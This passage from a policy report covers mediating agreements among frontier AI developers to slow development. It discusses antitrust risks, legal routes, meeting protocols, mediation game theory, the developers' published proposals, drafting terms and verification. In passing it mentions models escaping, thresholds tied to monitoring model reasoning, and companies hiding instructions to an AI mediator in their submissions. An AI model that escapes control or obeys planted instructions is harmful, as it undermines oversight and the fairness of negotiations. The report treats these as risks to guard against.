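- A law requires the tests and the pauses. The antitrust problem then largely disappears, since companies that obey a law aren't conspiring. Felstead thinks Congress is unlikely to pass one soon.

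He mainly argues that the features that make a pause work also prove that the companies agreed to it. Plaintiffs in antitrust cases often struggle to show that rivals made an agreement and didn't just happen to behave alike. A signed text with firm commitments, a duty to notify the others, inspections and penalties for cheating would give them that proof. The deposit of 20 that made it worthwhile for A to keep its word in the two-developer example would also be excellent evidence in court.

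Vaguer terms are easier to defend in court, but they give rivals less reason to trust each other. A convener who wants a strong agreement on release or pace should therefore obtain legal protection before drafting the terms, rather than weakening them to satisfy the lawyers.

### Why a go-between doesn't remove the risk

Alaga and Schuett suggest that involving a third party could avoid some antitrust concerns, but the benefit is limited because rivals can conspire without speaking to each other. In what lawyers call a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, competitors (the spokes) coordinate through an outsider (the hub).

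In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the manager of two Texas cinema chains wrote to eight film distributors. He asked them to require cinemas that showed their films after the first run to charge at least 25 cents and stop running them as double features. Each copy of the letter named all eight recipients. There was no direct evidence that the distributors had discussed it among themselves, but the Supreme Court held that they had conspired, because each knew that the plan depended on the others and took part.

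In the e-books case, Apple signed separate contracts with five large publishers before it opened its online bookshop in 2010, and kept each one informed about which others were joining. The contracts let the publishers raise prices together. In 2015 a federal appeals court upheld the finding of a conspiracy, and Apple paid $450 million even though it wasn't a publisher.

A mediator between AI developers could easily do something similar. It might privately ask A and B to answer yes or no to 45 days of testing. If both say yes, each has accepted the same proposal knowing that the other received it and that neither acceptance counts alone. The Sherman Act doesn't require the go-between to profit, so it could still apply to a safety mediator with better motives than Apple's.

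Recent cases on pricing software raise a related concern. According to Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026), two federal appeals courts made liability depend on whether the software pools competitors' unpublished information. A mediator who collects each company's private limits also pools such information. Those cases concerned prices, so the comparison is imperfect, but a careful lawyer would still worry about the similarity.

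European law is at least as strict with go-betweens. The European Commission fined AC-Treuhand, a Swiss consultancy, for organising meetings of two chemicals cartels, collecting sales data and helping members settle their disputes. The consultancy argued that it wasn't liable because it didn't sell chemicals, but the EU's highest court rejected that argument in 2015. A mediator therefore needs its own lawyer, separate from the companies' lawyers.

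### Six lawful routes

A unilateral commitment takes no time to arrange and can cover anything a company does by itself, including a pause, but the company has to decide alone. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's charter, in which the company promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that gets close to human-level AI first. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but the other project would have to accept the help, and the two would then have an agreement.

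A public offer to slow down if rivals do the same is also riskier than an unconditional promise. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Valassis, a printer of newspaper advertising inserts, of using a call with investors to invite its only rival to end a price war. The FTC could object to the invitation even if the rival didn't accept. An unconditional promise is therefore safest, but companies in an assurance problem are least willing to make one. Embedded evaluators help somewhat. Holland & Knight notes that a company can admit them without coordinating with anyone, and if they publish what they find, rivals gain some confidence without exchanging promises.

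Standards work lets companies agree on how to test models, report incidents or protect model weights. Courts usually apply the rule of reason if the process is open and each company remains free to ignore the standard. Standards work can be slow. For example, SAFA's founders expected to need until the end of 2026 or later just to launch it. aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel* warns that a company that helps set a safety threshold can influence when a competitor's model passes it.

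In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring recruited people to join a fire-safety association and vote against allowing plastic pipes. The Supreme Court refused them antitrust immunity, even though plastic pipes might well have had real safety problems. SAFA's founders would take a similar risk if they alone voted on rules for open-weight models. A 2004 law limits the damages a standards body can owe if its procedures are open and balanced and include appeals, but it doesn't protect the companies that take part.

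A business review letter goes further because it concerns one specific plan. The companies describe the plan, and the Justice Department tells them whether it currently intends to challenge it. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) finds that such reviews often take months. But in 2020 the department promised to answer requests about the pandemic within seven days of receiving the necessary information. A convener could reasonably ask for a similar deadline after an incident like the attack on Hugging Face. The letter wouldn't stop customers or states from suing, though.

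The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives some protection against private plaintiffs. It guarantees the rule of reason for qualifying joint research, and companies that notify the government owe only actual damages, rather than triple, if they lose in court. They can start work immediately because the notice isn't due until 90 days after they sign a written agreement. Felstead argues that well-drafted safety projects could qualify, while Just Security argues that the Act will generally be unavailable because urgent work doesn't fit formal contracts. Both are probably right, since Felstead discusses planned joint projects and Just Security discusses a researcher who needs to warn a rival the same day. Neither treats a pause as covered, because the Act excludes agreements that restrict output.

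Section 708 of the Defense Production Act might cover a safety agreement among AI developers. It lets the president or a delegate bring companies together to make a voluntary agreement when conditions may threaten national defence, which the Act defines to include protecting critical infrastructure. Officials supervise the meetings, and the attorney general must find that no agreement less harmful to competition would achieve the purpose. Companies that follow the agreement have a defence against antitrust suits, including private ones.

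The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this section in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment. Putting the agreement in place took about three months. Using the section to slow AI development would be a stretch, since past agreements have mostly helped the government obtain or move supplies. Still, using the existing law could be much quicker than passing a new one, if the White House were willing.

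A statute offers the strongest protection. An agency "waiver" is only a promise not to sue, and Congress would have to act to stop anyone else from suing. Senators introduced a bill that would do this on 23 July (AIP, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026*, 2026). The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (Schiff and Banks, 2026) would protect two kinds of cooperation. Companies could exchange information and help each other with listed security risks, and they could agree to delay or limit the training, testing, release or use of AI. The listed risks include weapons, theft by hostile states, attacks on critical infrastructure, loss of human control, and AI that improves itself in a way that makes any of these likely.

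Companies would have to give the Justice Department written notice before any joint delay, but wouldn't need its approval. If sued, the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that any other purpose was insubstantial. This could be difficult for companies that also save billions by slowing down. The department could still ask a court to stop a delay that was likely to increase the overall risk, for example by letting a less careful developer take the lead.

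Office of Senator Banks (2026) quotes a Google executive who supports the bill. Latta's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* had proposed a similar exemption in the House, and *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports an attempt to attach one to the annual defence bill. In the closest precedent, the Justice Department and the FTC issued a joint statement on sharing information about cyberattacks in April 2014, and a law with a similar exemption followed 20 months later.

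While they wait, companies can lobby together. Since *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), the Supreme Court has generally protected competitors who jointly ask the government for a law, even one that would harm their rivals. A mediator can therefore help A and B draft the testing rule they want Congress to impose, as long as they don't start following it together before Congress acts.

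### Europe and Britain

American protection wouldn't bind regulators in Brussels or London. Article 101 of the EU's main treaty bans agreements that limit or control "technical development", and a limit on pace fits that description quite well. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning exhaust gases better than the law required. Mayer Brown notes that regulators can act on an exchange of information even without a formal agreement. Companies can claim an exemption if they show that their agreement promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, goes no further than necessary and leaves enough competition. British law has a similar ban and exemption. The EU and British authorities have both published guidance on environmental agreements and can advise informally on new questions,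 but neither wrote that guidance with AI safety in mind. A convener planning a pause should approach them at the same time as Washington.

### The dispute over an exemption

In his 12 September essay, Amodei wrote that the government wouldn't have to join the companies' talks but should issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Miller (2026) describes this as permission to discuss joint limits on the pace of development. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reports that AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption, so they may want more in private than Amodei requested publicly.

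Altman replied that OpenAI didn't think companies needed to wait for an exemption before they started to give each other confidence. He and Amodei may disagree less than it appears. Companies can admit evaluators, publish test results and write standards under current law, as Altman suggests. But an agreement to wait 60 days before using a new model in research, for example, would need the protection Amodei wants.

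Six days after Amodei's essay appeared, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California on behalf of all paying subscribers. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which made the subscriptions less valuable. Their main evidence is that Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly endorsed the essay on the day it appeared. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the complaint also cites the employees' July statement as a sign that the coordination began months earlier.

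According to AP's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking the government for regulation. Their lawyer takes the danger from AI seriously, but argues that private agreements between profit-seeking companies would make it worse.

On the public facts, the case looks fairly weak. Courts require more than similar behaviour, and three executives who praised a rival's essay didn't settle how much to slow down, when or for how long. The subscribers would also have to show what they lost. Still, the suit should worry a convener, because the plaintiffs rely on the same public statements that made the moment look ripe for talks in September. If the three had met Amodei in private the week before, the case would be much stronger.

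The federal agencies have offered little encouragement for an exemption. On 15 September, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said people should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for one while lobbying for new regulation, though he called this his personal opinion (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested that existing law already leaves room for safety work. He promised a meeting to any frontier developer with a specific concern (Mondaq, *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*). Jonathan Kanter, who held the post under Biden, also thinks genuine safety work needs no exemption.

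These assurances don't seem to have persuaded the companies' lawyers. Just Security quotes testimony by Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, about distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers to copy its abilities. He said that antitrust concerns had made members cautious about discussing even how to detect it, and that they had not discussed how to counter it. All of them would gain from stopping it, so the legal worry must be fairly strong. Just Security concedes that rivalry may also keep the companies apart. The article isn't neutral, because its authors helped to shape the Schiff and Banks bill.

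New guidelines could help sooner than a law. The agencies withdrew their general guidance on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, and ProMarket reports that in February 2026 they opened a joint inquiry into replacing it. CEI, a free-market research group, was among those that urged the agencies to cover AI safety in the new guidance. The comment period closed in May, and aicentral wrote that the agencies had issued no replacement. One proposal would protect research collaborations with less than 25% of the market, which would do little for an agreement among the largest developers. Ferguson opposed withdrawing the old guidelines, so he may well accept new ones even though he dislikes exemptions.

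No one has pointed to any antitrust protection for the companies in the Accord. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) sets out its terms and mentions no exemption. The president's approval wouldn't be enough to protect them. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that oil companies weren't immune even though officials knew of their scheme and tacitly approved it, because Congress hadn't authorised it. The Accord's internal controls raise little concern, since each company runs its own, but its regular meetings on standards need more care. Ferguson is a vice chair of the White House task force that follows up on the Accord, so the companies could at least ask him early what he would object to. But his agency is investigating several AI companies over possible harm to consumers, so they may hesitate to tell him much.

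### A protocol for meetings

Mondaq advises companies to define a collaboration narrowly, exchange little commercial information, keep making their own decisions and consider whether they are shutting anyone out. A convener could divide the subjects roughly as follows:

| Subject | Usually reasonable with lawyers present | Wait for legal protection | Keep out of the room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | How a model escaped and how to prevent it | A joint promise to withdraw similar models | Names of customers and lost sales |
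| Tests | Methods, and how to report results | A joint promise not to release models that fail | Expected revenue from a model under test |
| Security | Threats, flaws and protective measures | A joint refusal to deal with a supplier or developer | Prices paid to suppliers |
| Release | A law the companies would all support | A common waiting period | Each company's launch dates |
| Pace | Published measures of progress | A common limit or a pause | Plans to buy computing power |

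The meetings themselves could follow these rules:

1. The convener writes down the safety problem and explains why the companies need to discuss it together. Any developer that meets published criteria may attend.
2. Each company brings a competition lawyer, and the convener brings another. Any of them can stop the discussion.
3. For technical subjects, companies send safety and security staff, not the people who set prices or launch dates.
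4. The lawyers approve a written agenda in advance, and the meeting keeps to it. The same limits apply at dinner and in group chats.
5. The convener reads out the forbidden subjects at the start. They always include prices, costs, customers, wages, unpublished product plans and ways to exclude a competitor.
6. If someone raises a forbidden subject, a lawyer objects and the discussion stops. If it continues, the others leave, and the minutes record who left and when. Under EU law, a company that stays and says nothing may count as having taken part.
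7. One person keeps accurate minutes of who attended, what they discussed and which documents they exchanged. Nobody deletes anything. A promise of confidentiality from a mediator may not withstand a court order, so everyone should write as though a judge will read it.
8. The mediator follows the same rules in private conversations, and keeps a log of what each company disclosed and what it passed on.
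9. Unless a legal route covers a joint decision, the meeting ends without any promise about release or pace. Each company decides later by itself and records its own reasons.

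## Running the talks and writing the terms

Once a convener has a lawful subject and a list of companies, the talks usually go through four stages. The mediator visits each company separately, writes a single draft and keeps revising it, brings together people authorized to commit their companies, and then collects signatures. The talks that ended the Bosnian war in 1995 went through much the same stages. American and NATO power did much to produce that agreement, but a mediator with no power can still use the same procedure.

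### From separate visits to signature

According to *Mediators*, a short essay on the Bosnian case, Richard Holbrooke travelled between the presidents of the different sides dozens of times in six to eight weeks. These visits settled the broad points before the presidents met for the final talks. Bosnia would remain one country with two governments, which would divide the land 51 to 49. Other diplomats had proposed this division the year before, but Holbrooke got the sides to accept it. *Mediators* is based on a skim of Holbrooke's book and ChatGPT's answers to questions, so its details deserve some caution, though the outline matches the well-known history.

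A mediator could visit five AI developers several times within a month. On each visit it would ask which outcome the company fears most, why the company wants the number it is asking for, and who inside the company must approve a deal. The mediator should call a joint meeting only after these visits have settled who will take part and roughly what the agreement will cover, because a failed meeting may convince everyone that no deal is possible.

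In many negotiations, each side brings its own text and defends it. A mediator can avoid this by writing the only draft and keeping control of it. Roger Fisher and William Ury describe the method in *Getting to Yes* (1981), using the 1978 Camp David talks between Egypt and Israel as an example. The American team listened to both sides, wrote a draft that neither had to accept, and asked what was wrong with it. After 13 days and 23 drafts, the Americans asked both sides to accept or reject the text.

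A mediator between AI developers would likewise ask each one what a clause would stop it from doing, not whether it agrees. Nobody has to concede anything, because the text belongs to the mediator until the last day. But whoever writes the draft can influence the result, for instance by how they define a frontier model. The mediator should therefore send every company the same list of changes and reasons, without saying who asked for each change. This works better with three or more companies, since with only two, each could easily guess which changes the other asked for.

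Holbrooke took the delegations to an air force base in Dayton, Ohio. The base could securely house more than 800 staff and attendants, and it kept the leaders away from comfortable surroundings where they would have had little reason to finish. Nobody was to speak to the press, which kept the leaders from bargaining through leaks. Everyone who had to approve the deal was there with full authority to do so, and the talks finished in 21 days.

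In September 2026, the heads of the AI companies publicly endorsed a slower pace before they had agreed on any terms. Everyone in the talks should keep offers and drafts from the press, but not the fact that the companies are meeting. If the mediator publishes the list of participants, the agenda and the final text, it will be harder to accuse the companies of forming a secret cartel. Anthropic, Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, may also have to tell their shareholders about a delay that affects their results, so the lawyers should decide in advance who announces what and when.

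Chief executives won't spend three weeks in talks, but two or three days may be enough if the draft is nearly finished. The mediator has to find out who has the authority to commit each company. Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, for example, but Alphabet would probably have to approve a delay that cost it revenue. A meeting on model releases or the pace of development also needs the people who set launch dates, so it should wait for legal clearance.

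The presidents initialled the agreement at Dayton on 21 November 1995 and signed it in Paris on 14 December. AI developers could use a similar gap between initialling and signing to get approval from their boards. Each company would then send a signed copy to the mediator, who would release the copies only when all of them had arrived, so that no company would be bound before its rivals.

### What a mediator may do with secrets

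The American *Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators* (2005) forbid a mediator to pass on what it learns in a private session, directly or indirectly, without the consent of the person who disclosed it. A mediator that learns each company's limit and then proposes a number that fits all of them indirectly reveals something about those limits. The mediator therefore needs permission to use a secret in a proposal as well as to repeat it.

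A practical way to get this is to sort what the company has said into three groups at the end of each visit:

- facts that the mediator may repeat to the other companies
- facts that it may use in shaping a proposal, without saying where they came from
- facts that it may not use at all.

The mediator should read the list of permissions back to the company before leaving. Within those permissions, the mediator may keep quiet, present a company's idea as its own, or say that it thinks a deal is possible. It shouldn't tell A that B has refused 60 days if B hasn't. A would learn the truth as soon as it spoke to B, and neither would believe the mediator again.

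A mediator can also reveal a secret by refusing to answer a question. If it has answered every similar question but refuses when A asks whether B would accept 60 days, A will learn something from the refusal. A careful mediator declines all such questions from the start, even when it has nothing to hide.

No mediator should promise complete secrecy, because a company might mention in private that one of its models has escaped and that the company hasn't told anyone else. Before the first visit, the mediator's terms of engagement should state which emergencies end its duty of silence and whom it will then tell. Some companies may say less as a result, but concealing an accident in progress would do far more harm.

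### How withholding information can prevent a breakdown

*Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) compares a mediator who can only make proposals with an arbitrator who can impose them. In its model of two sides on the edge of war, the mediator prevents as many wars as the arbitrator, as long as the mediator hears each side in private and doesn't reveal everything they say.

This example adapts the model to two developers, using invented numbers. Suppose A and B can share 100 if they agree, but only 80 if they race. Each knows whether its own next model is strong or ordinary, and thinks there is a 40% chance that the other's is strong. If they race with equally good models, each gets 40. If only one model is strong, its developer gets 60 and the other gets 20.

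A developer with a strong model expects 52 from racing (0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 40), so it would turn down an offer of 50. A developer with an ordinary model would like to pass it off as strong. The mediator asks both in confidence and then follows a rule that it has explained in advance:

1. If both say that their models are ordinary, it proposes 50 each.
2. If only one says that its model is strong, the mediator proposes 60 for that company and 40 for the other three times out of four. Otherwise it proposes 50 each.
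3. If both say that their models are strong, it proposes 50 each with a probability of 37.5%. Otherwise it walks out, and they race.

Suppose A has a strong model and the mediator offers it 50. A can't tell whether B has an ordinary model and the mediator has made its less common proposal, or B also has a strong model and the mediator has stayed. These cases are equally likely, with a 15% chance each (0.6 × 0.25 and 0.4 × 0.375). Racing is worth 60 to A in the first case and 40 in the second, an average of 50, so A has no reason to refuse the offer. If A knew that B's model was ordinary, it would race, because 60 is more than the 50 on offer.

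The mediator's walkouts remove the gain from bluffing, even though they can end talks between two developers with strong models that would both accept 50. Under the rule, a developer with an ordinary model expects 47 whether it tells the truth or bluffs. If the mediator always stayed, bluffing would raise that to 54.5.

The talks now fail only when both models are strong and the mediator leaves, which happens 10% of the time, and an arbitrator could do no better. If A and B had to state their strength openly to each other, the same formulas imply that honest talks would fail at least 13% of the time. A proposal of 50 each, made without asking either side, would fail whenever at least one model was strong, which is 64% of the time. In this example, most of the gain comes from learning how strong the models are, and confidentiality adds a little more.

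The result depends on the mediator being neutral, having no information or money of its own, and being trusted by both sides to keep what it hears confidential. Kydd argued that a mediator needs some bias to be believed, but his mediator brings its own information about the other side, while this one only handles what the parties tell it. The result also depends on the sides being uncertain about who would win a fight. Hörner and colleagues note that Fey and Ramsay found no advantage in shuttling privately between the sides when each was unsure only of the other's costs. AI developers hide both their strength and their costs, so the result probably applies to part of their problem.

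The hardest assumption to meet is that the mediator will actually walk out. Hörner and colleagues concede that mediation may be no better than direct talks if the mediator can't commit to leaving. A mediator that took the job to prevent a race would find it very hard to abandon two companies that were both ready to sign. In practice no mediator will draw lots to decide whether to leave, but it can tell the companies at the outset what would make it leave and that it won't explain a departure.

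### When knowing more makes a race worse

Information about rivals can also do harm when there is no agreement. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model teams that race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses how many precautions to take. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus precautions wins. Only the winner's precautions affect the chance of a disaster, which hurts everyone. In the model, the danger tends to rise as teams learn more about each other's skill, and about their own.

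Suppose two teams each value a safe win by their rival at a fifth of their own. Full precautions set a team back 1 point in the race, and each team's skill is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.8. The model then implies a 50% chance of disaster if neither team knows any skill level. If both know both levels, the average chance rises to about 67%. For example, a leader that is 0.2 ahead can take only a quarter of full precautions, because if it took more, its rival would gain by cutting its own and overtaking. A leader that knows it is more than 0.4 ahead can be safer than it would have been without knowing. Knowing skill levels therefore raises the risk of disaster when the race is close, as it is among the main American developers.

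Their model makes strong assumptions too. Each team chooses its precautions only once, only one team can win, and the teams cannot make an agreement. If they could make one, the same information might help them keep it.

OpenAI acknowledged that publishing its perplexity figures shows competitors more clearly where it stands. A mediator could collect such figures in confidence and announce only whether anyone had crossed an agreed level. Rivals would then know whether everyone was complying without learning who was ahead.

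### Matching conditional offers

A mediator can also use private answers to find a delay that several companies would accept together. Suppose that it asks four developers how long they would delay their next release, and on what condition:

| Developer | Longest delay it would accept | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| A | 12 weeks | B and C join |
| B | 6 weeks | A joins |
| C | 8 weeks | A and B join |
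| D | None | |

The mediator starts with the longest delay and works down. At 12 weeks, B and C are unwilling, which leaves A without partners. At 8 weeks, C is willing but B isn't, so A's and C's conditions aren't met. At 6 weeks, all three can join. The mediator announces 6 weeks for A, B and C without revealing anyone's limit.

The announcement still reveals some information. Everyone can see that D has stayed out, and A and C can guess that somebody's limit was close to six weeks, though not whose. If the mediator considers only even numbers of weeks, A and C can't tell whether that limit was six weeks or seven.

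The method works badly if companies understate their limits. If B claims it would accept only three weeks, the delay falls to three weeks and B can release its model sooner. A and C may expect this and shorten their own answers. But suppose outside tests take five weeks, so A and C see no point in a shorter delay. B's claim would then end the talks, although six weeks would have suited all three. B doesn't know A and C need at least five weeks, so it can't tell how much it is risking.

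One remedy is for the mediator to ask instead how long a joint delay each company would most like, and adopt the shortest answer. If A would most like eight weeks, B five and C six, the delay is five weeks, which is what B wants. A and C could change it only by naming an even shorter delay, which they would like less. The economist Hervé Moulin proved in 1980 that under rules of this kind no participant can do better by lying, provided that each likes outcomes less the further they are from its ideal. The drawback is that the companies get a delay of five weeks when they would have accepted six.

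Like any joint limit on release, this exchange needs legal clearance first.

One proposal would replace the human mediator with a language model in secure hardware, a part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner can't read or change. Each company would check the model's instructions in advance, then send its limits and conditions in encrypted form. The model would report only whether a deal was possible and on what minimum terms, and the system would delete everything else. Unlike a simple formula, a language model could handle a condition such as "except for safety research". Software could also be programmed to quit the talks under fixed conditions. Hörner and colleagues' mediator must do this, but a person might not.

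The proposal is only a sketch, and it has several weaknesses:

- Companies could understate their limits to a model as easily as to a person.
- The model might favour some kinds of outcome without anyone noticing. Many of the most capable models also belong to companies that would be taking part.
- A company could hide instructions to the model in its own submission.
- Researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from hardware of this kind.
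- If the system deletes the submissions, the companies can't later show a court what they exchanged.
- The model can't check whether anyone keeps the agreement.

When each party's answer is just a number of weeks, standard cryptographic methods can find the shortest one without revealing the others to anyone, so using a language model adds risk for little benefit.

### What the companies have offered so far

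The leading developers have published several offers that a mediator could start from. In its June statement, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if others verifiably did the same. This resembles A's entry in the table, but without the number. Anthropic didn't specify how long the pause would last, which developers had to join, or what would count as verification. It also stated only an expectation, which is weaker than a promise.

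Amodei proposed three steps in September, but Anthropic committed unconditionally to only one, embedded evaluators. The other two depend on what rivals and governments do. Amodei wanted developers to take adequate time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had, but he didn't say how much time is adequate for a single model. For the whole effort, he thought even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it well.

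According to The Indian Express, Amodei says that American companies shouldn't slow down unilaterally if Chinese laboratories are free to keep advancing. He would rather widen the American lead over three to five years and negotiate limits from that position. A mediator would have to ask him what Chinese progress would lead Anthropic to abandon an agreement with its American rivals, because otherwise the agreement would have an unwritten exit condition.

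On 30 November he published five principles for a law:

1. Companies assess the risks of a frontier model before they train it or use it internally, and not only before release.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models, and the government can block their release, training or internal use.
3. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
4. A significantly more capable model may not help to build its successors for perhaps 60 to 90 days.
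5. An agency sets capability thresholds and blocks models that pass them without matching safeguards.

Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, reports that the agency could substantially lengthen the waiting period, probably with narrow exceptions for safety and security work, and could block a model even if it didn't pose an imminent danger. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, adds that Amodei wants the law to be a minimum that states could exceed. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) includes critics who want an outright ban on superintelligence, but describes his outline as more detailed than anything from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft or xAI.

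The waiting period is the most precise term that any developer has offered. Anthropic's version lasts 14 days, though The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that it could grow. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of models might separate the start of self-improvement from the most dangerous capabilities. Six waits of 14 days would total 12 weeks, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months, close to the year or two that Amodei hopes to gain. The real delay would be shorter in both cases, since researchers can keep working with older models while they wait.

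Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published their own proposal on the same day. They want limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and these limits could loosen as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Developers would have to show they had sufficient safeguards before crossing each threshold. For the first threshold, OpenAI would focus on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes Altman calling this "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot.

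OpenAI's post on perplexity supplies some of those details. It proposes an industry standard that sets a first limit on development and states what developers must achieve before they exceed it, such as a better way of monitoring a model's reasoning. OpenAI uses the logarithm of perplexity, where lower is better. GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. The company expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't say whether the limit should come before that point. Developers would also have to agree on how to measure perplexity.

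| Proposal | Trigger | Scope | Duration | Adjudicator | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's June statement | Other developers verifiably slow down | Developers near the frontier, without names | "Temporarily" | None named | Presumably when others resume |
| Amodei's three steps | None stated | Democratic countries first | Adequate time | Evaluators confirm safety work; nobody settles disputes | Unclear, but depends partly on China |
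| Amodei's five principles | A significantly more capable model, or a capability threshold | Frontier companies | 60 to 90 days before work on successors; no fixed limit at thresholds | A government agency | For a blocked model, adequate safeguards |
| Anthropic's own wait | Each model that advances the frontier | Anthropic's research on capabilities | 14 days | Anthropic | Anthropic can end the experiment |
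| OpenAI's limits | A capability level, using perplexity and other tests | All frontier developers | Until developers show sufficient safeguards | None named | A milestone in monitoring |

Amodei and OpenAI use different vocabularies, but both would make progress beyond a threshold depend on safeguards. OpenAI has the better trigger because it names something to measure, while Amodei specifies a length of time and an agency to make decisions. A mediator could reasonably combine these in a first draft. Amodei's five principles are for legislation, whereas OpenAI writes about shared standards. This difference needn't prevent talks, because in September Amodei also wanted companies to set voluntary standards while they waited for a law.

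### What a usable text must fix

As the table shows, the companies have mostly left open who makes decisions and how a company can withdraw. An agreement that several rivals can follow has to specify five things.

The trigger should be an event that everyone can date. "When a model becomes dangerous" is too vague, because two honest companies could disagree for months about whether it had happened. A failed test, as in the scheme by Alaga and Schuett, is much better if the agreement specifies the test and the failing score. Amodei's "significantly more capable" would also need a number. The agreement should specify who reports the event and how soon, since a company could otherwise postpone its obligations by delaying the test.

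An agreement's scope is the set of companies, models and activities it covers. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level are developed within a given jurisdiction. The agreement must specify the capability level, the jurisdiction, and whether it limits training, internal use or only release. The exception for safety work needs especially careful drafting, because a model that gets better at finding security flaws usually gets better at programming too. One solution is for the evaluators to approve a list of permitted projects in advance.

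A draft agreement could borrow its definition of which companies are covered from the framework that Anthropic published in June. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that the framework would cover developers that use more than 10^25 computing operations to train a model and either have more than $500 million in AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Hot Air objects that Anthropic's sample legislation sets the threshold at 10^25 when today's frontier models take about 100 times as much. The objection is sound if computing power is the only test, but weaker if the financial conditions also apply.

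A delay can last for a fixed period or until a result is achieved. A fixed period is easy to plan for, but may end before the safety work does. Parekh reports that Anthropic has instead paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. A condition like this ties the delay to its purpose, but rivals and competition authorities would worry about a shared delay with no end date. An agreement can combine the two approaches by setting a minimum and a maximum length and allowing the delay to end between them if a test is passed.

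Every agreement also needs an adjudicator for cases its drafters didn't foresee. OpenAI accepts that interpreting shared standards will require judgement, but doesn't say whose. At Dayton the parties couldn't agree on who should control the town of Brčko, so they left it to an arbitration panel and signed the rest of the agreement. AI developers could do the same with a disputed definition. The adjudicator shouldn't be the mediator, who knows what each company was secretly willing to concede. The parties must also agree on what happens while a case is pending. If the disputed work can continue, a company gains time by starting a dispute.

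Exit is the hardest term to write. Nobody will have confidence in an agreement that is too easy to leave, and nobody will sign one that is too hard to leave. In the four-company example, the obvious danger is that D could release a better model while the others wait. A, B and C might each want to leave as soon as they hear a rumour about D. It would be safer to require a finding by the adjudicator first, and then to try a shorter delay before abandoning the delay entirely.

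With legal clearance, the six-week agreement between A, B and C might then read roughly as follows:

1. Trigger: the clock starts on the day a company finishes training a model that scores above the agreed level on the agreed tests. The company runs the tests within three days and reports the result to the evaluators within 24 hours.
2. Scope: until the clock runs out, the company will not release the model or use it in research on more capable models. It may use the model for safety and security projects on the approved list.
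3. Duration: the wait lasts six weeks. The adjudicators may end it after four if the model has passed every safety test. Only all three companies together can extend it.
4. Adjudicator: three people, whom the companies choose before signing, rule on any dispute within five working days. The disputed work stops until they do.
5. Exit: a company may leave after 30 days' notice, but must first complete any wait that has begun. If a developer outside the agreement releases a comparable model, any signatory may ask the adjudicators to shorten the wait to three weeks for all.

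## Checking that each company complies

Under the six-week agreement between A, B and C, A can't see when B finished training a new model, what the model scored on the agreed tests, or whether B's researchers used it during the wait. To find out, A needs verification, which is a way for the parties or outsiders to establish whether everyone is keeping an agreement.

### What a breach would look like

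Some promises are much easier to check than others. These are rough judgements:

| Promise | Evidence of a breach | Who could see it | How soon | Can outsiders check it now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run agreed tests | Missing records, or different scores when an outsider repeats the tests | A tester with the same model | Days | Yes, if the tester gets the model |
| Meet a security standard | Missing controls, or a trial attack that succeeds | Inspectors and hired attackers | Weeks | Partly |
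| Report incidents | An incident in the company's logs that no report mentions | Staff, evaluators, victims | Days if an outsider suffers harm, otherwise months or never | Partly |
| Delay a release | The model is on sale | Everyone | The same day | Yes |
| Limit training | More computing than the company declared | Staff, evaluators, suppliers of computing power | Weeks to months | Only roughly |
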